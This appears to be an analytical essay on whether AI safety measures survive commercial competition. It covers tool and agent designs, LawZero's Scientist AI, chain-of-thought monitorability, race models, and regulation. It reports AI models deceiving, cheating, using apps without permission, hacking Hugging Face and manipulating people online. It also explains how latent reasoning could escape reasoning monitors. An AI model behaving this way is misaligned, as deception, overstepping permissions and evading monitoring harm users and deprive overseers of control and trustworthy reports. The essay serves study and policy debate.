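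Wrongful refusals most resemble the short range of Edison's direct current, because both matter little to most customers but make the product unworkable for a few. Direct current suited a shop near Pearl Street but could not serve a farmhouse five kilometres away. A filter that an office worker never notices may stop a chemist several times a day, and a competitor can win that chemist by filtering less. But a better classifier can wrongly refuse the chemist less often without removing the protection, while Edison could not reach the farmhouse without raising the voltage.

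## Do AI designs that are safer because they do less find users?

Edison made his system safer by keeping the voltage low, but the low voltage also kept the system from reaching distant customers. Some AI researchers have proposed a similar tradeoff, in which the design itself limits what a system does. For example, an AI that only answers questions can't delete anyone's files. A filter, by contrast, leaves a model able to do nearly everything it could before.

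A limited design can lose customers because it costs more for the same job or because it can't do the job at all. Edison's system had both problems, since the rising cost of copper eventually made it too expensive to be practical. A careful buyer or a government can pay a higher price, but paying more doesn't help if the product can't do the job.

### Tools that answer and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps. Google Maps planned routes far better than he could, but it only displayed a route, and the driver decided whether to follow it.

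*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool AI and agent AI. Both start by calculating which action would most increase some chosen quantity. A tool then summarizes the result for a person, including likely side effects and alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Suppose someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. A person using a tool would read both plans and reject the first, but an agent might carry it out.

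Tools and agents differ only in the last step, so a developer who has built a good tool has already done much of the work of building an agent. The route planner in a driverless car, for example, is part of an agent. The owner of an Edison station, by contrast, needed new generators and transformers to switch to alternating current.

Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to be a tool by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that a tool AI would not be simple to build and was not obviously what developers would or should build, according to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One difficulty is that the tool would have to summarize its plans for people. A plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps, and a person who reads a one-page summary has to trust that the tool picked out the steps that matter.

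The writer Gwern Branwen made the economic case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for a person. If planning a trip takes fifty small actions and the traveler needs ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals take more than eight minutes. He also argues that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because a system that learns to choose actions can also learn which data to study, how long to think and when to look something up.

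The second part is weaker as an argument about products. A developer can let a model choose what to read without letting it spend money or send email, so a company could use much of what Branwen describes and still sell a product that only answers questions. The first part is harder to rebut. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the same commercial explanation, that AI companies build agents because users want them.

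Recent adoption figures support this. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a personal agent called Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. It can browse the web, send email and book travel. Within six weeks, by 21 October, more than 10 million people had set it up, which is between 2 and 3 percent of the two countries' population (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Setting up a free product takes little commitment, so the better evidence is that a quarter of these people used it every day. The most common use was shopping, and the average purchase was more than $200. Meta's chief executive gave these figures to investors, so he had a strong incentive to choose flattering ones.

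OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month, and extended them in December to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a user count. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A chatbot could explain the same policy, but the user would first have to know that the price had dropped.

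Agents are also more expensive than tools. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Dots went first to the top subscribers partly because the agents need so much computing. Osmonbekov describes Muse as expensive to run. People are choosing agents despite the cost, so the tool's disadvantage is almost entirely its limited reach. Agents are also getting cheaper. Forlini notes that OpenAI told reporters one of its newer models does the more challenging everyday tasks for about a seventh of what an earlier one cost.

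Companies have kept some of the tool's safety by having users approve some of an agent's actions. ChatGPT users, for instance, have to approve purchases made through its payment feature. This takes a few seconds and protects the user's money, as long as the requests are rare enough that people still read them.

A pure tool like Google Maps may keep its customers where an agent would add cost and risk with little benefit. A driver is at the wheel anyway, so software that only displays a route leaves them little extra work. Similarly, a doctor has to examine the patient and sign the prescription, and some people just want to know something. Direct current kept the city centers for a similar reason, since it ran motors and charged batteries well there, regardless of how safe it was. But Dots are a feature of ChatGPT, so the same subscriber can ask a question or hand over a task. The tool survives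 as the cheaper part of a product that also includes an agent, much as General Electric sold both currents.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a more capable system that still doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals. The paper suggests using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

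Yoshua Bengio believes that imitating human writing can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and that further training on the answers people prefer can teach it to please or manipulate them. He wants a system that learns about such behavior without adopting it, and in *Introducing LawZero* he compares it to a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one."

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in detail:

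1. Software sorts the training data. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and mathematical proofs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said something, so "the earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote on this date that the earth is flat".
2. A model called the Predictor learns to account for these records. For each recorded claim it also has to estimate whether the claim is true. A second model, the Explainer, suggests other statements that might explain the evidence.
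3. A user submits a statement and the Predictor estimates the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05.
4. Before releasing the answer, separate code asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if it doesn't. If the difference is too large, the user gets no prediction.

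The Predictor's estimate, Q, should come as close as possible to an ideal probability, P:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement, x is the context and D is the training data. P is the probability a perfect reasoner would assign to the statement, given some initial assumptions and all the data. With more computing power, Q should get closer to P, so the system should become both more accurate and more honest.

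The check in step 4 compares log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the system withholds an answer when

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where the designers choose the threshold α. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates that answering would carry a 30 percent chance of harm. If the chance without an answer were 1 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, meaning that the odds of harm had gone up 42-fold.

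A system that only predicts could still try to make its predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly on purpose. To prevent this, LawZero trains its Predictor only on a fixed set of data and never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit even with the check in place:

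chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Possible Predictors can be grouped by how badly they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. R may be small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise by accident, and C may be small because nothing in the training rewards such answers. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C in a working system.

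Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting in step 1 has to achieve but have no finished method for doing it. LawZero has published theory about Scientist AI and an experiment testing whether other developers' models could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a sympathetic account from November 2026, predicts that LawZero will demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

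LawZero announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives the figure in Canadian dollars. That is a lot of public money for an organization without a product, but Meta alone spent almost 35 billion US dollars on data centers and other capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, or about 380 million US dollars a day.

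The case against the usefulness of tools also applies to Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) promises "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is true, a perfectly accurate Predictor couldn't book a flight. Its owner could turn it into an agent by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, then carrying out the one most likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but their argument doesn't cover the safety of such larger systems. LawZero is nevertheless working on extensions that act, and the present argument covers less of the system the further they extend it.

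The quality of the predictions is also uncertain. The claims about accuracy describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, and they depend on assumptions about language that Bengio and colleagues say still need testing. A real Predictor would have limited computing power and would compete with models whose developers can reward any behavior that improves results. It could be honest but less well informed than an ordinary chatbot.

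LawZero's first product could reach users without replacing their agents. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's staff of about 40 are starting with a guardrail that other companies could attach to their own models. The Predictor would check each action before the agent took it. These checks would add to the price, because each needs at least two probability estimates, and more if the Predictor averages over several explanations. An agent that takes hundreds of actions could become noticeably slower and more expensive. Existing filters add perhaps 1 percent to the cost of running a model, so LawZero would have to catch harms that they miss to justify a higher price.

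Selling guardrails is a more promising niche than selling forecasts, because the market for guardrails grows with the market for agents. Scientist AI would then be a safety device fitted to the riskier technology, like the fuse Edison designed for Pearl Street. LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin "we'll still be opening champagne bottles" if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

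### Reasoning in words or in numbers

Readable reasoning is already the normal design, as direct current was in 1886. A reasoning model writes out steps that researchers call its chain of thought. A person or another model can read these steps and look for mistakes or signs of bad intentions. The text leaves out some of what the model computes, but on a hard enough problem the model has to write down some of the work to reach the answer.

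Reasoning in words also loses information. At each step the model computes an internal state, a list of several thousand numbers. From this it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next step from there. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while an internal state of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 64,000 bits. In latent reasoning, the model feeds the whole state back into itself without turning it into a token, so it could pass on up to nearly 4,000 times as much information at each step. It could also keep several possible answers open instead of committing to one.

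The real gain must be much smaller, since most of those bits may be useless for the problem and a text-writing model also keeps some of its earlier internal activity. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta tried latent reasoning on GPT-2, a small and old model. It solved 97 percent of a set of logic puzzles, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning, and took less than a third as many steps. On school mathematics it also took about a third as many steps, but got only 34 percent right, compared with 43 percent for written reasoning. Latent reasoning is also harder to train, because a model can learn written reasoning from countless worked solutions, while no similar collection of good internal states exists.

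At Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, 10,000 tokens of written reasoning cost 40 cents. If a large model could reason just as accurately in a third as many latent steps, at the same cost per step, the reasoning would cost about 13 cents. Written reasoning would then cost three times as much, a wider gap than Edison faced one kilometer from his station. For now, the possible disadvantage is in price. It would become a disadvantage in reach only if latent reasoning solved problems that written reasoning could not, and the logic puzzle results slightly suggest that it might.

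Latent reasoning would also be much harder to inspect. A monitor that reads English could not follow it, because the reasoning would be in numbers. The same number may mean different things in different models or at different points in one calculation. Researchers can recover some of the meaning with other tools, but they would have to build and check those tools for each model.

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organizations warned that developers could lose the ability to read their models' reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to measure how well people can monitor that reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. That would include weighing the loss of readable reasoning before adopting a new design. The recommendations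 did not commit any of the companies to keeping their models readable.

Researchers have since made progress on measuring monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores, one for whether a reader can follow the reasoning and one for whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can assign the scores, so the test is cheap to run. In tests published in December 2025, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computing. Developers can already choose to use that extra computing to get more readable reasoning.

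Models may become harder to read even if nobody adopts latent reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent models can do more without writing anything down, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring their written reasoning. As a remedy, it proposes training models to write reasoning from which a monitor can predict their behavior. This worked whether or not a model's reasoning had become less informative. It isn't yet clear how well the improvement survives further training.

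Readable reasoning is more likely to keep a niche than either of the other limited designs, because developers benefit from it themselves. An engineer can read it to find out why a model failed, and a customer in law or medicine may need to see the steps before relying on the answer. A company could sell latent reasoning for quick questions and keep written reasoning for agents that handle money or important systems. But customers would find it hard to insist on written reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it. A customer who sees only a summary has no easy way to tell whether the model still reasons in words.

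## Does competition between AI companies push safety out?

Customers can't see most of an AI company's safety precautions. They rarely know how long it tested a model, how well it secures its computers or whether it delayed a release. A company that hurries may win customers with a better model without losing any over its carelessness. If its competitors hurry too, they could all end up taking risks that none of them wanted.

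### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

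score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

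When two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 don't know their own or each other's capability, each has a 50 percent chance of winning if they choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance to 51 percent. Winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance is worth 0.01 × s. But the team also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5. The gain is larger than the loss whenever s is above 0.5, so both teams cut their safety to 0.5, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. At full safety, each team would have had the same chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

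Now suppose that both teams know their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The weaker team gets nothing if its rival succeeds, so it is willing to drop every precaution, for a score of 0.5. The stronger team can stay ahead only by keeping its safety just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster is about 70 percent. In general, a leader who is ahead by a gap Δ chooses

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, the same leader could afford a safety of 0.6. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, leaving it with less than a 30 percent chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the weaker team has no reason to race.

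The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, µ and e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With µ = 2, a small cut in safety improves such a team's chances so little that it takes every precaution. Teams that know everyone's capability sometimes find that they are nearly level, and then they cut their precautions sharply. When they find that they are far apart, they can't offset this added risk, because they can't be safer than teams that already take every precaution. A team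 that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so if all the teams are weak, the winner will have taken big risks.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied a similar race between states building a dangerous military technology. In their model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that learn they are close reduce safety drastically. The modeled race is usually safer when states know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, as in the last row of the table. AI companies already know roughly how capable they are and can test each other's products on the day of release, so they can't be completely ignorant of capabilities.

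### Whom a disaster harms

The 2013 model assumes one race with one winner, in which safety always slows a company down. It leaves out customers who might prefer a careful company and governments that might require companies to be careful. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes when it restates the model.

*To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption, that the risk of harm falls only on companies that ignore safety. Companies develop an AI over a number of rounds, and safe ones pay an extra cost and move more slowly. But a reckless company can ruin itself and leave the market to a careful one. Each assumption fits some of the dangers of AI. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the company that made it may lose the customer. If a model helps someone release a deadly virus, the company that made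 it is in no more danger than its competitors.

Shared harm can produce a particularly bad result. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies race at full speed however large the possible catastrophe is. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, D the damage it does, and suppose p is the same whoever builds the AI:

value of winning − pD

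value of coming second − pD

The difference between them doesn't include D. A company that holds back gives up the value of winning and is still exposed to the catastrophe its rival may cause.

But a careful company may be less likely than its rival to cause the catastrophe, which is the main argument for Anthropic's existence. Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with invented numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, Anthropic would be making a mistake by stopping alone.

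That conclusion depends on Anthropic's presence not speeding up the race. Suppose its presence does speed up the race and lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten points whoever wins, to 70 percent if Anthropic wins and 50 percent if a rival does. If Anthropic stays in and wins with probability q, the chance of a good outcome is 50 + 20q percent, compared with 60 percent if it stops. It should then stay only if it is more likely than not to win. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

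*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more companies leads them to put more into speed and less into safety, because each has more to gain from getting ahead. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though each should expect to end up worse off as a result.

A company that has fallen behind won't necessarily race, though. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a trailing state won't use a risky technology before it catches up, as long as the competitors are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable.

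### Spending safety on speed

Safety measures that slow a company down less should give it less reason to skip them, but a company can also use a safety improvement to go faster. Trager, Bova and colleagues built a model of this tradeoff, and *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces it with a puzzle. In the puzzle, researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns the method, but a few years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

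For example, suppose a model carries a 10 percent risk of some accident, and a new method halves that risk. A company that was willing to accept 10 percent can keep the safer model, or it can build a more capable one and return to 10 percent. Pressure from rivals gives the company a strong reason to build the more capable model. Railroads likewise used Westinghouse's air brake to run longer and faster trains.

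A company can trade a safety improvement for speed only if it is able to go faster. One already working at the limit of what anyone knows how to build may have to keep more of the improvement as safety. New technology could move that limit, as *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* acknowledges, and some of the risk would then return. The fall in the cost of filters doesn't by itself show that AI has become safer, because companies may have used the protection to release models they would otherwise have held back.

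### Anthropic's success

Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, according to Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). They have succeeded commercially. In November 2026 Anthropic had the top-ranked public model. It also went public that month, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close.

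This success is consistent with the 2013 model. In that model, when capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and a large lead allows it to be careful. A safety-first developer may therefore be ahead because it is very good at building AI. The model does rule out a lot of safety in a close race. Amodei says that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so according to the model they should be taking few precautions. Their choices when safety and speed conflict are a better test, and OpenAI and Anthropic both faced such a choice in the autumn of 2026.

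OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. OpenAI gave up a valuable release, because people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

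OpenAI lost fairly little, however, because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers would also have noticed the faults. An agent that lies about its work and uses apps without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI therefore had much the same reason to hold it back as refrigerator makers had to stop using gases that poisoned families. It would be more impressive if a company shelved a model that its customers loved and that endangered only people other than its customers.

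On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" for such a close race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up about half of it.

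Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Dearnaley pointed to other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety. He also noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and thought Chinese companies were falling behind. If he is right, the delay fits the race model fairly well, because a leader can do more safety work when its rivals slow down.

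Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, to $98.85. That is a gain of roughly $130 billion, based on the first-day valuation. But share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei had also proposed laws that would slow his competitors. Investors may have thought six weeks didn't matter much.

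### Six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached a similar conclusion about the danger. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimate that Anthropic's postponement of one training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models can spend those weeks finding better methods that will benefit the next model.

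The estimate measures only time, so the delay could reduce the danger by more than three days' worth if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal and better aligned. But the estimate also makes the delay weaker evidence against the race model, because a company that loses so little ground hasn't given up much speed for safety.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one more capable than any before it) in research on improving later models. AI companies increasingly use their models to build better ones, and Amodei fears that this process could speed up beyond anyone's control. Lifland says that if the wait continued throughout this acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The second delay is longer because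 each new generation of models adds another wait.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this isn't independent support. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says the new offer amounts to slowing to 85.

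### Weaker promises

Companies have been less willing to commit in advance to stopping. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

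Anthropic dropped that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In its announcement (2026), the company described the new version as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. The policy provides for published risk reports and outside reviews. But Anthropic also gave competition as a reason for the change. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports another statement in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

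This is the best evidence for the race model, because a safety-first developer gave up a specific precaution and named its rivals as a reason. The policy now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), from July. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits the company with doing so openly, rather than quietly breaking the promise when a valuable model was ready.

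A year earlier, OpenAI had made its own rules depend on what its competitors do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how it handles models that could cause severe harm, for instance by helping to make biological weapons. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", on four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

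Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. Its reasoning resembles that of the shared-catastrophe model, in which a company's restraint achieves little once a rival has gone ahead. In the 2013 model, teams can cut safety to a very low level in many small steps, each a response to the last. OpenAI's fourth condition would keep it from falling all the way to its rival's level of safety, but the least careful company in the industry could still determine how careful OpenAI has to be.

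### Those who left

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. He said researchers who saw the danger kept going because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

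Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He gives two recent examples: hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

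David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in early October. He said the company was sprinting from one launch to the next with too little time to be careful (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He told NPR that OpenAI's culture was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson objected that this "guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

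Electricity companies also learned by trial and error, and their equipment eventually became much safer. But a failure in the 1880s usually killed one person. Robinson's comparison is with nuclear power plants, where a single failure can be too serious for trial and error.

A few resignations are weak evidence about an industry, because satisfied employees don't usually explain in public why they stay. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is a better guide to how common these worries are. It describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down.

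Yoshua Bengio asks safety-minded researchers to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that their work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also wants them to join groups like his own nonprofit, LawZero, so he has an interest in their leaving. But if the most cautious employees go, the companies will still build the next model, with fewer people inside who might object to releasing it.

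### Safety as a way to recruit

Amodei believes that competition can also push companies toward safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic publishes a safety method or adopts a responsible practice, some researchers join because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

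Edison had no such advantage. The linemen endangered by high-voltage wires were easy to replace, but frontier AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about what they are building. By choosing where to work, these researchers can hurt a careless company even if its customers don't notice the carelessness, and the resignations are part of that harm. However, Amodei's evidence comes from his own experience of recruiting, and he has a stake in believing that his strategy works. This pressure also seems most likely to spread practices that barely slow a company down. A rival can copy a published filter without losing its place in the race, which would be harder with a long pause.

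Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Its commercial success doesn't show that customers pay for safety, because its best model is also the most capable one on sale. Measuring how much customers value safety would require seeing which they choose when two models are equally capable but have different safety records.

Anthropic has kept up with its rivals by building the same kind of AI and adding safety measures that let it stay near the front. General Electric did much the same after its 1892 merger, when it sold alternating current and kept Edison's fuse. Edison's low-voltage standard is closer to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, since both limited how far the company could go. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the earlier policy required it to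 stop as soon as its own safeguards weren't ready.

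## Can rules make safety pay in AI, and who is trusted to ask for them?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and cited its competitors as one reason. A law that held those competitors to the same promise would have removed that reason. Laws can also change how much a careless company pays after an accident and what customers know about the products they choose between.

A developer that cares only about profit will take a precaution when

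v + λ × (p₀ − p₁) × D > c + s

The right side is the cost of the precaution, where c is the price of the work and s is the sales lost to rivals that skip it. On the left, v is the extra revenue from customers who can see the precaution and want it. p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the precaution, D is the damage an accident would do, and λ is the share of that damage the developer would have to pay.

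Suppose a precaution costs a developer $8 million plus $20 million in lost sales, and cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. It is worth taking because it prevents $40 million of expected damage. But if the developer would pay for only a quarter of the damage and customers can't see the precaution, the developer would lose $28 million to save an expected $10 million, so it skips the precaution. A rule that binds every rival removes the $20 million in lost sales, and the remaining $8 million cost is less than the $10 million saved. Making the developer pay for all the damage also works, because it raises the expected saving to $40 million. Letting customers see the precaution works only if they will pay more than $18 million extra for it.

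### Duties on every developer

The European Union's AI Act has applied to the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can order a model off the market or fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

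California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In Europe, a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million for the same conduct.

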